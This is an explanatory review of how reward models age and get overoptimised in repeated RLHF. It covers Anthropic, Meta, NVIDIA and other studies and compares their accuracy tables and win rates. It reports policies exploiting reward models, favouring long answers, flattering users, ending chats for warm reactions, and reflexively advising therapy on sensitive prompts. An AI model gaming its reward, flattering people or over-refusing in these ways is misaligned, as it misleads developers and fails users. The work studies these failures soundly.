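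A second test used existing labels to look for overoptimisation. The researchers split their labels in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its replies with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Any team with old labels can run this check without collecting new ones. It can miss a lot of overoptimisation, though, because both halves contain the same kinds of replies, and neither reward model was trained on replies that nobody judged.

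Crowdworkers also compared versions of the refreshed policy from different stages of training. They rated later versions considerably higher, but the improvement was smaller than the reward model had predicted. Part of this score gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies added to existing conversations, while crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations instead, its predictions came much closer to their choices. A team that calculates the score gap from old prompts could therefore overestimate how badly its reward model judges new replies.

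The final reward model, trained on all three sets, was right on 74% of test comparisons from the first set, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Accuracy was lowest on the newest outputs even after a refresh but, as with the summaries, this does not by itself mean that the labels have aged.

### The matched comparison

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the refreshed policies to earlier ones trained on the first two sets. But the refreshed policies were trained using about 20% more labels, a reward model that could process twice as much of a conversation, and better reinforcement learning settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two new policies.

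The experiment compared two policies with 52 billion parameters, both trained only for helpfulness and with the same settings. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons, all collected on the initial model. The other policy's reward model learned from the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets. Crowdworkers compared versions of the two policies from various points in training and clearly preferred the one whose reward model learned from the mixed labels.

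This is the strongest evidence from human annotators that newer labels are more useful than the same number of old ones. It matches the simulated result in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, where a mix of old and new labels also beat an equal number of old labels.

Several other things differed between the two runs. A third of the mixed labels were for the best-of-16 replies, which came from the initial model rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from showing annotators better replies, which a team can do without repeatedly retraining the policy. Each run also took training prompts from its own labelled conversations, so the mixed run used prompts from more recent conversations, which may have been more like those in the final test. The crowdworkers also changed, and Bai and colleagues think their quality probably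 improved during the project, so the newer labels may simply have been better. There was only one run for each set of labels, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to chance.

The experiment also does not measure how quickly reuse does harm, because each policy trained once against its own reward model rather than over many rounds against a frozen one. Both policies started from the initial model, so the experiment provides no human evidence on whether new labels can repair a policy that has already overoptimised.

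Earlier in the project, many policies responded to anything slightly sensitive with the same exaggerated advice to see a therapist. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimised for harmlessness and underoptimised for helpfulness. More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because crowdworkers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the assistant and then chose the *more* harmful reply. Their choices taught the reward model what to avoid, but rarely what a thoughtful response to a harmful request would look like. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have people choose the best reply in future.

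### What a new trial would cost

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this matched comparison with real annotators. Asghari and colleagues' large comparison of schedules used a simulated annotator. Production projects such as Meta's Llama 2 and *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) collected human preferences in repeated batches, but did not run a frozen pipeline for comparison. Two other studies with people address related questions. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of feedback for an agent that builds towers on request, and leaves open how best to alternate training with data collection. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), researchers returned a model to live users after each round of training, but the model learned from the users' behaviour in a game, without asking them for feedback.

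*Skywork-Reward-V2* includes the recent experiment closest in method. It compared labelling procedures by having the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs. The researchers first checked that reward models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of each other. Giving annotators extra information about each task and what a good answer needed raised the reward model's score by 1.1 points. The full procedure, which also let them use search engines and other language models, raised it by 3.2 points. A team that improves its labelling procedure while refreshing its labels could easily mistake the benefit of one change for the benefit of the other.

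Cost and secrecy probably explain the shortage of trials. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the cost of repeated human data collection at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. It also says that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them, so outside researchers can't easily reconstruct a comparison from others' labels.

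Suppose a team wants to compare four rounds of training with a frozen reward model against four rounds with refreshes, using 40,000 labels per run. The frozen runs can all share the same 40,000 labels on the starting policy. Each refreshed run can start with 10,000 of these but then needs 30,000 of its own, because its policy will develop differently. If the team does three runs of each kind to separate the effect of refreshing from luck, it needs 130,000 labels. Testing the policies after every round, with 1,000 prompts, three judges per prompt and three pairs of runs, adds 36,000 judgements, for a total of 166,000.

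The human judgements would cost about $216,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per pair. The total would be $332,000 to $830,000 at the $2 to $5 per comparison given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and $17,000 to $116,000 at the Skywork project's 10 to 70 cents. A trial with only one run of each kind would need about half as many judgements, but it would have the same weakness as the 2019 comparison.

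Computing would add to the cost of this trial, which would involve 24 rounds of policy training. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy once, though newer hardware is much faster.

Timing may be harder to arrange than money. Anthropic's crowdworkers produced about 4,400 comparisons a week on the refreshed policies, so 166,000 judgements would take around nine months at that rate. Annotators could change a good deal over that period, as they did in Bai and colleagues' project. The team can reduce this problem by training the frozen policies last, so that annotators can label a shuffled mix of pairs for both kinds of run in the same weeks and under the same instructions.

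## Production records: how well old reward models judge newer outputs

A company that keeps collecting labels while its chatbot changes can test an old reward model on newer batches at almost no extra cost. Meta has described two such projects in detail. It didn't keep a reward model frozen in either project, but for the second it published the accuracy of four reward models of different ages on the same four batches of human labels.

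### Weekly labels for Llama 2-Chat

Llama 2-Chat, released in July 2023, was a family of assistants with up to 70 billion parameters. According to its technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, picked the better of two responses from different versions of the model, and rated how much better it was. They labeled 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356.

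Meta collected labels on the latest model's outputs before each new round of tuning because, its researchers wrote, a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on kinds of output it has not seen. They cited earlier work for this claim and published no measurement of it from their own project.

Accuracy rose as the batches accumulated and had not levelled off by the end. This doesn't show that new labels were more useful than old ones, because the total number of comparisons was also growing fast. The first seven batches held only a fifth of all the comparisons.

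The final reward models agreed with annotators on 63.2% of helpfulness comparisons and 64.5% of safety comparisons. These figures depend heavily on which pairs are in the test. The helpfulness model agreed with annotators 80.7% of the time when they rated their choice "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time when they rated it negligibly better or were unsure. Such close pairs became far more common in later batches as the models improved, and Meta also asked annotators to write harder prompts as the project went on. If a test set went from equal numbers of clear and close pairs to four close pairs for every clear one, the same reward model's accuracy would fall from 67.7% to 59.9%, even if its training labels applied just as well to the newer outputs.

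To look for overoptimisation, Meta also scored its policies with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. The two reward models' scores had not diverged, and the researchers suspected that the repeated updates were helping. Their method resembled the safest configuration in Wolf and colleagues' simulations, since they pooled the labels and started each of the five versions from the base model. New labels did not prevent every kind of damage, however. Version 3 was trained only on version 2's best responses and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed such losses by adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data.

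### Four reward models, four batches

Meta's second project produced the language model behind AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. In each cycle, Meta sampled recent conversations, and annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging. Meta then trained a new reward model on both old and new labels and used it to help train a new policy.

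Annotators produced static labels by reading an existing conversation and comparing possible final replies. They produced interactive labels by chatting with the character themselves and comparing two replies at every turn. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on four batches from late 2024.

| Kind of label | Newest labels in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
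|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Static | October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Static | November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| Static | December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| Interactive | September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Interactive | October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Interactive | November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
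| Interactive | December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

On static labels, the September model's accuracy fell 15 points on the October batch, dated only 25 days later, then hardly changed over the next ten weeks. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing on the October batch. If it had lost two thirds of its remaining advantage with each later batch, it would have scored about 52% in November and 51% in December. On interactive labels, it lost its whole advantage on the October batch.

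The October model followed the same pattern, dropping 16 points on static labels and then not changing further. Newer labels did not always help with a batch the model had not seen. The September and October models scored almost the same on November's static pairs, and the September model did slightly better on December's. The November model scored at least four points higher than both on the December batch, but was still far less accurate than the December model. The table has no batch sizes or margins of error, so differences of one or two points mean little.

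Adding labels from a batch restored accuracy on that batch every time and never reduced accuracy on an older batch by more than two points. Harder pairs can't easily explain the drop in accuracy. The December model judged December's static pairs slightly better than the September model judged September's, so the later pairs were probably not much harder.

If Meta had used the September model to label 100,000 of October's static pairs, about 42,800 of those synthetic labels would have contradicted the annotators, compared with 27,900 from the October model. The human share of the data would have been the same in both cases.

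Pooling the test labels would have hidden much of this drop. The September model scored 65.2% on all static labels up to December, well above its accuracy on any of the three later batches. A team that adds new pairs to an old test set and reports only the overall accuracy could easily miss a drop as large as Meta's.

### What changed between batches

Each drop coincided with a new policy, which is the most obvious explanation. Meta released version 10 a week after the September batch, version 11 a week after the October batch and version 12 a week after the November batch. But if distance from the September policy were the main cause, the September reward model should have become less accurate as later versions moved further away. Its accuracy stayed flat across the later batches, which fits this explanation only if the first policy change had already made most of what the reward model had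 learned useless. The labelled replies also did not all come from the newest policy, because Meta drew some from a pool of models and produced others by having a model rewrite replies.

The prompts changed too, because each batch included new conversations. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested the two kinds of change separately. They took a reward model that was 72.3% accurate on English summaries and machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell to 70.3% with translated sources, 65.7% with translated summaries and 64.4% with both. Unfamiliar responses therefore reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did, although a translated summary is a poor proxy for a reply from a later policy. The total drop in accuracy was also only about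 half of Meta's.

The reward model's confidence would have been little help in detecting a drop in its accuracy. With translated summaries, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from 14.5 to 20 points. When LeVine and colleagues instead replaced words at random, small changes reduced accuracy faster than confidence.

Meta was also changing the product. Version 9, released in mid-September, could make pictures on request, and version 10 could send them unprompted. The October batch may therefore have included situations that were rare or absent in September's. Meta also changed the questions for annotators in response to new features and failures. Its researchers write that they kept the labelling guidelines largely consistent, but they adjusted them after version 12 overused emojis, possibly in time for the December batch.

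The remaining explanation is that each reward model learned features specific to its own batches. Suppose that, in September, annotators often compared a policy's reply with a rewritten one and usually preferred the rewrite. A reward model could score well just by recognising the style of September's rewrites. If the rewriting instructions changed in October, this shortcut would stop working, and the model's accuracy would drop sharply that month and stay level in November, even if people's preferences and the quality of the policy's replies had stayed the same.

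Two other results are consistent with this. Adding labels from three more batches raised accuracy on September's static pairs by only 1.7 points. If labels mostly teach general preferences, more of them should help on every batch. Meta's researchers conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct patterns of preference. In a separate experiment, they split one set of pairs from user traffic into training and test sets. Training raised accuracy on individual annotators' labels from about 59% to at most 61.5%. In the table, by contrast, adding a batch's static labels raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points.

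The contrast may only reflect different amounts and kinds of data. Or the test pairs in the table may have been unusually similar to the training pairs. In its discussion of the table, Meta does not say how it separated test pairs from training pairs. If the tests included training pairs, or other pairs from the same conversations, every reward model would score well on batches it had trained on and much worse on all the others.

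The table can't separate these explanations because the policy, prompts, product and batch all changed together. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested changes in responses and prompts separately. For responses, they kept the prompts the same and generated responses with an 8-billion-parameter model before and after preference training. For prompts, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles labelled by the same annotators.

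The paper's main finding concerns the scores implied by a policy trained with direct preference optimisation, which some pipelines use to label new data. These scores were about as accurate as ordinary reward models on familiar data, but on average 3% less accurate in five settings where the data differed from the training data, and 7% less in the worst. A team that reuses its policy as its own reward model may therefore see accuracy fall further than it would with an ordinary reward model.

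A company with Meta's records could run a similar test cheaply. The September and December policies could both reply to prompts from both months, and the same annotators could label the replies from all four combinations in the same week. They could also label a second September batch, drawn from different conversations and kept out of training, to show how much accuracy falls when almost nothing has changed. With 1,000 pairs in each of the five sets, sampling error would be about 1.6 points, small compared with a 15-point drop. The 5,000 labels would cost about $6,500 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 each.

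Even that test would not reproduce a frozen pipeline, because Meta trained its later policies with newer reward models. Training therefore did not push those policies towards the September model's particular errors. If Meta had kept optimising against the September model until December, that model's accuracy could have fallen well below 50%, as in the three-response example.

### Version 12

Meta tested each new version on real users for seven days, typically giving it to 10% of traffic and keeping another 10% on the current version. It measured engagement breadth (how regularly users engaged at all) and engagement depth (how much those who engaged used the product). It also calculated how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's, on prompts from users and on prompts from internal testers.

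| Version | Reward-model win rate, user prompts | Reward-model win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
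| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user prompts, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth did not measurably change. The margin of error on the depth figure is 2.7 points either way, so the decline could have been as small as 0.2% or as large as 5.6%. Meta's researchers concluded that they had optimised the policy so hard that the reward model became unreliable on its outputs. On internal prompts, the reward model scored the previous version higher.

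Meta then decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, but its appendix gives version 14 a win rate of 68.1% on user prompts. Version 11 was also above the limit. Versions 11 and 14 had the largest gains in breadth and large gains in depth, so a strict 65% limit would have blocked two of Meta's best updates.

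The difference between the two win rates is a better warning sign in these records. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. A team can calculate it without new labels, so it suits a frozen pipeline. But one failure is not enough evidence to set a threshold, and the difference would not reveal an error that the reward model makes on both sets of prompts.

Version 12 also shows that regular refreshes don't prevent overoptimisation. It came out a week after the November batch, so its reward model had probably learned from labels that were only weeks old. Old human labels may therefore not have been the problem. Meta had experimented with models that predict users' behaviour, such as whether they will continue a conversation. The researchers cite version 12's failure as one reason they stopped using those predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning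 and used them only to select training examples. This suggests that version 12 had been trained with the predictions as a direct reward.

The opposite also happened when a reward model that did badly on the next batch apparently produced a good update. The October model was right on only 55.7% of November's static pairs, but version 11, released a week after the October batch, increased engagement depth by 18.2%. Meta does not specify which reward model it used for each version, and other changes may have contributed. Still, as the theory predicts, accuracy on pairs is an imperfect guide to whether an update will help.

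### Newer prompts with the same starting policy

Meta separately tested how much the age of the prompts matters. It ran reinforcement learning twice from the same version of the policy, once with prompts from the latest model's conversations and once with prompts from earlier models' conversations. In a test on real users, the policy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Meta gives no margins of error for these figures, but the depth gain is larger than that of most complete version updates in the table.

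A prompt in this pipeline is the conversation so far, including the chatbot's earlier replies. Training on old prompts therefore teaches the policy to continue conversations it might no longer have, in a style it might no longer use. In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that it could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns.

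Some of the benefit that teams attribute to new labels may therefore come from the new prompts collected with them. Bai and colleagues' matched comparison has the same problem, because the run with newer labels also used newer conversations. The result is encouraging for a team with a frozen reward model, because recent prompts cost almost nothing once a product has users. But Meta was regularly refreshing its reward models. The September model did no better than chance on later interactive chats, and recent prompts would probably help much less if the reward model can't rank the replies to them accurately.

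### Engagement as the goal

Meta's stated goal was engagement, and annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. A reward model with 74% accuracy in the table therefore agrees with annotators 74% of the time about which reply is more engaging, which may not be the more honest or useful one. The tests on users have a similar limitation, because hours spent talking to a flattering character would count as an improvement even if the user later regretted them.

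Even feedback from current users can reward the wrong behavior. Meta found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Its researchers link this bias to OpenAI's problem with sycophancy in ChatGPT. Users also tended not to react to clarifying questions and to reward the final answers that followed. A model trained on those reactions learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions.

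*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test of policies trained on a signal of this kind. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a "love" reaction. They then tested three policies, which gave this prediction no weight, moderate weight and high weight, on real users with at least a million prompts each. Policies that gave the prediction more weight received more love reactions, so anyone judging only by users' latest reactions would have chosen the one with the highest weight. But that policy also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often react warmly when saying goodbye, as Meta found with the thumbs-up.

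## Reports from pipelines that kept the human labels fixed

Several public projects ran three rounds of training without collecting any more human labels, and most of their models kept improving. But Meta, which collected new labels in every cycle of *CharacterFlywheel*, saw its older reward models do badly on the newer batches.

### NVIDIA's 10,000 labelled pairs

The largest of these projects produced Nemotron-4 340B, a 340-billion-parameter assistant. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), over 98% of its post-training data was synthetic. NVIDIA reports using only about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for training by imitation and half for training on preferences.

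The preference half is HelpSteer2, a dataset whose annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a response earns a 4 for helpfulness if it fully matches the spirit of the request, and a 0 if it misses the point completely. NVIDIA trained a reward model to predict all five ratings and combined them in a weighted sum. NVIDIA found that this design separated helpfulness from length better than pairwise training did. Developers can also change a weight, such as the one on verbosity, without collecting new ratings.

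To build more preference data, NVIDIA had several intermediate versions of the assistant respond to each prompt. It used an answer key or a checking program to pick the better response where one was available. For all other prompts, it first used a language model as the judge and kept a pair only if the verdict stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. It later switched to the reward model, which was right on 87% of the difficult chat pairs in RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 54% for the language model.

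NVIDIA used the first preference set, of 160,000 examples, for direct preference optimisation (DPO) and the second, of 300,000, for its own method, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). The 10,000 human pairs amounted to 2% or 3% of all the preference data, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

DPO keeps raising the preferred response's odds even when the two responses are almost equally good. RPO instead trains toward a specific change in log-odds, proportional to the difference in their reward-model scores. If the scores are 3.5 and 3.2 and the penalty strength is 1, the target is to multiply the better response's odds by exp(0.3), or about 1.35. Mistakes about near-ties therefore do little damage, but a response that the reward model overrates by several points still gains a lot.

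NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO. Each round used the previous checkpoint as both its starting point and its reference policy, which lets gains in reward accumulate across rounds.

| Test | Before RPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, marked out of 10 by GPT-4) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 61.7% | 78.2% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
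| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.5% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.1% | 70.7% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.4% | 78.5% | 78.6% | 78.7% |

All five scores ended higher than they began, but much of the improvement came in the first round. On MT-Bench, the second and third rounds together added only 0.01 points.

The human labels may have contributed little to the biggest gain, which was on IFEval. NVIDIA built some of its training prompts from the same kinds of checkable instruction that IFEval uses, and programs could judge the responses. It also trained on GSM8K's training problems, which come with answers. A program that counts paragraphs is as accurate in round 3 as in round 1, so labels like these stay accurate as the policy changes. NVIDIA says the reward model judged most of the preference data, but doesn't say how many labels came from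 answer checkers.

MT-Bench is a better guide to the reward model's contribution because many of its questions are open-ended. The score fell by 0.09 in round 3. The test has 80 two-part questions, so this is equivalent to about 14 of the 160 answers each losing a point. That could easily be chance, or the start of a decline that a fourth round would have made obvious.

It is also unclear whether the reward model scored the outputs of rounds 1 and 2. NVIDIA describes a single set of 300,000 examples and does not say that the policy generated new responses between rounds. If all three rounds used the same responses, the reward model never scored outputs that had been optimised against it during those rounds. Having to score such outputs is the main risk with a frozen reward model.

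### A draw with GPT-4

NVIDIA also had annotators score the final model's answers to 136 prompts alongside those of a late-2023 version of GPT-4. NVIDIA's model won 28.19% of the comparisons, tied 46.57% and lost 25.24%. These percentages correspond to 115 wins, 190 ties and 103 losses, or three judgements per prompt. A lead of 12 wins in 408 comparisons is well within chance, so the two models did about equally well.

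The annotators also rated the length of each answer and found 20% of the NVIDIA model's answers too long, compared with 26% of GPT-4's. At least on these prompts, three rounds of training had not led to extremely long answers.

This is good evidence that 10,000 human-labelled pairs can support a competitive assistant. It can't show whether more human labels would have made a better one, because NVIDIA did not train a second model with refreshed labels. The human comparison also covered only the last checkpoint, so people might have liked the round 1 model at least as much.

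Most of the automatic tests measure ability, and a model can get better at mathematics while its advice moves further from what people want. The five HelpSteer2 ratings also leave out safety. The final model resisted fewer than 30% of attempted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Without figures for earlier rounds, readers can't tell whether reusing the labels affected this result.

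Later tests suggest that the reward model had weaknesses that longer training could have exploited. It scored 92.0% on RewardBench, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists it at 69.5% on RM-Bench, which tests reward models on pairs of responses with slight differences in content and controlled differences in style. When the worse response had the better style, the reward model was right only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A later NVIDIA reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, scored higher on RewardBench, at 93.9%, but only 47.8% on those pairs. A policy trained for long enough against either model might learn to improve its style at the expense of content.

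### Three rounds on other people's labels

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected no labels of their own. They wanted a recipe that groups without money for annotators could copy, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on ten public datasets containing about 849,000 pairs. People had labelled about 273,000 of these pairs, or 32%, and GPT models had labelled the rest.

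The largest human set came from Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022, and the second largest consisted of Reddit users' votes on one another's comments. None of the human labels were for the new policy's outputs, even at the start. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* paper argues that public datasets, including Anthropic's, "need to be updated to remain effective" as language models improve.

The old labels still helped an 8-billion-parameter policy a great deal. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote several responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst. Dong and colleagues then used DPO to train the policy on all the pairs so far. Unlike NVIDIA, they kept the starting policy as the reference throughout, which limits total drift.

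The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. Corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, the policy's win rate rose from 10.2% before the three rounds to 31.3% after them. Its MT-Bench score rose from 7.69 to 8.46. Dong and colleagues tabulate only the starting and final scores, so it's hard to say how much each round contributed. They also trained a policy once on a different, fixed dataset, and its win rate was 22.5%. Because the datasets differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of repeated rounds.

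Dong and colleagues suggest that reuse works because a reward model usually generalises better than a policy does. Judging an unfamiliar answer may be easier than writing a good one. If so, a reward model can stay useful on answers that differ somewhat from its training data, though this doesn't establish how different they can be.

The responses also grew much longer. The average correlation between score and length was only 0.06 among the starting policy's responses, but Dong and colleagues report that the repeated rounds amplified the bias. The final responses were even longer with another public reward model, whose correlation was 0.19.

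Subtracting 0.001 points from the score for each character made the final policy's responses 42% shorter. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose to 38.1%, but its score on Arena-Hard, a test with 500 harder prompts, fell from 29.1% to 22.1%. The tests rank the two policies differently because AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length and Arena-Hard did not, so people would have to judge which set of answers is more useful.

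A pipeline can keep its training labels fixed and still depend on new human judgement to decide how far to optimise. Dong and colleagues could reach a win rate of 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2, but only with a significant drop on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. They chose which policy to present after a human evaluation on some randomly selected prompts.

### One reward model, three training methods

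*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports results for every round. The frozen judge was PairRM, a public model with 0.4 billion parameters trained on human preference data. In each of three rounds, the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, wrote five responses to each of about 20,000 new prompts. PairRM compared the five, and the policy trained on the best and the worst.

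Their method, SPPO, changes each response's probability according to how often it would beat the current policy's other responses:

π_next(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π))

Here η sets the size of the update, and the current policy π is the reference, so the reference resets every round. The method uses a probability of winning instead of a raw score, which limits how much a response gains from being overrated. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that leads its rivals by five points has a 99.3% chance of winning, and increasing the lead to ten points adds less than one percentage point.

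For comparison, Wu and colleagues also ran three rounds each of DPO and IPO, which targets a fixed margin. The table shows length-corrected win rates from AlpacaEval 2, and its last column averages six public tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Method | Round | Win rate | Mean length in characters | Mean of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 17.1% | 1,676 | 65.7 |
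| DPO | 1 | 23.8% | 1,723 | 65.6 |
| DPO | 2 | 24.2% | 2,028 | 65.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 22.3% | 2,189 | 64.5 |
| IPO | 1 | 23.8% | 1,693 | 66.5 |
| IPO | 2 | 21.1% | 2,660 | 64.7 |
| IPO | 3 | 20.1% | 2,760 | 64.7 |
| SPPO | 1 | 24.8% | 1,855 | 66.7 |
| SPPO | 2 | 26.9% | 2,019 | 66.8 |
| SPPO | 3 | 28.5% | 2,163 | 66.4 |

With the same reward model and prompts, the win rate peaked at round 1 for IPO and round 2 for DPO, but was still rising at round 3 for SPPO. The share of labels that came from humans was also the same, so it can't explain the difference. The training method determined how much the policy could gain from the reward model.

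PairRM rated each new version above the previous one under every method. For DPO and IPO, its ratings kept rising after GPT-4's ratings had started to fall. This pattern is overoptimisation, with GPT-4 in place of people, and it appeared within three rounds. PairRM even ranked the final IPO policy above the final SPPO policy. Wu and colleagues think IPO had exploited PairRM's preference for long answers. DPO's late decline was worst in school mathematics, where accuracy fell from 41.9% before training to 32.3% after round 3.

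Wu and colleagues also used PairRM's comparisons of answers to separate prompts to choose the training settings for each method. A team without new human labels might do the same, and would then favour the settings that exploit the reward model most. The company Snorkel published a model trained with three rounds of DPO using PairRM. It reached a win rate of 26.4%, so the late decline isn't inevitable with DPO. However, its answers averaged 2,736 characters, and its accuracy in school mathematics was 36.8%, also below the starting policy's.

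SPPO gave stronger results when it started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Over three rounds against a tiny frozen judge, the win rate rose from 22.9% to 31.7%, then 35.2% and 38.8%. The average on the six tests also rose in every round, and responses grew by only 9% overall, so reusing the judge did no visible harm here.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether PairRM could still distinguish good outputs from bad ones. After each round, they sampled 16 answers to each test prompt from the Mistral policy, used PairRM to select one, and submitted it to the GPT-4 judge. If PairRM's choices had become useless, selecting from 16 answers would have been no better than taking the first.

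| SPPO policy | One answer | PairRM's pick from 16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.1% | 22.5% | 5.3 points |
| Round 1 | 24.8% | 28.7% | 3.9 points |
| Round 2 | 26.9% | 31.2% | 4.3 points |
| Round 3 | 28.5% | 32.1% | 3.6 points |

The gain shrank by about a third but remained positive, so selecting answers with PairRM still improved on the policy's own after three rounds. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence against overoptimisation. It is decent evidence that a little more optimisation would help, because picking the best of 16 moves the policy by at most 1.8 nats. But Snorkel's policy gained 3.6 points too, despite its long answers and weaker mathematics. A reward model can therefore still help choose among a policy's current answers after earlier training against it has done some damage.

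Any team can run this check with a few hundred prompts. The results would be far more convincing if people were the final judges, since GPT-4 may share some of PairRM's biases.

### Human labels as a guide for other labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used human labels to decide which existing synthetic labels to trust. The team began with 40 million preference pairs from public sources and ended with 26 million that it considered reliable. At the weekly rate given earlier, its annotators would have labelled roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs over nine months, or one for every few hundred pairs in the final set.

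Annotators added labels throughout the first stage, which ran for eight iterations, so the human labels were not fixed. In each iteration, the team trained a reward model and tested it on the human-labelled pairs. The system then looked for up to eight unlabelled pairs similar to each one the reward model got wrong, and two similar to each one it got right with 75% confidence. Language models labelled the pairs it found, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. This put most of the new labels where the reward model was weakest. By the end of the stage, the team had about a million pairs.

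The human labels stayed fixed only in the second stage, which processed the remaining millions of pairs automatically. If the reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, the team could keep the pair without further checks. If not, language models judged the pair, again guided by human-labelled examples. A second reward model, trained only on the human-verified pairs, also filtered the data.

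Curation mattered much more than dataset size. In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. Adding curated data did help, and the biggest gains came in the automatic second stage. In a smaller experiment on one iteration, having language models filter the pairs without human guidance raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

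The final 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. A modest number of careful human labels can guide a very large number of synthetic ones. Unaided language models did poorly, but that may not last, since the team could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models of 2025 at scale and today's models are much better.

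Skywork's success doesn't show that fixed labels remain reliable through repeated policy training. The public pairs came from many models and people, and nobody had optimised those responses against Skywork's reward model. The reward model's remaining errors were therefore not especially common in the data it labelled, though they can become so in a pipeline like NVIDIA's.

### What newer reports disclose

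It is unclear how many developers still train a general assistant as NVIDIA did in 2024. *Skywork-Reward-V2* and *CharacterFlywheel* describe their human labelling in detail, but both projects kept collecting labels. Research on frozen judges also continues. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts SPPO's updates according to how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning, and describes the original SPPO as getting its labels from an off-the-shelf reward model such as PairRM. Such work can improve what a policy learns from old labels, but it does not show how long those labels remain good enough.

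Training more on tasks with checkable answers can also reduce the number of human labels developers need. *Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that rewards based on such answers are increasingly used for mathematics and code, but says simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences. A company might therefore collect very few new labels overall and still update the reward model it uses for advice or creative writing.

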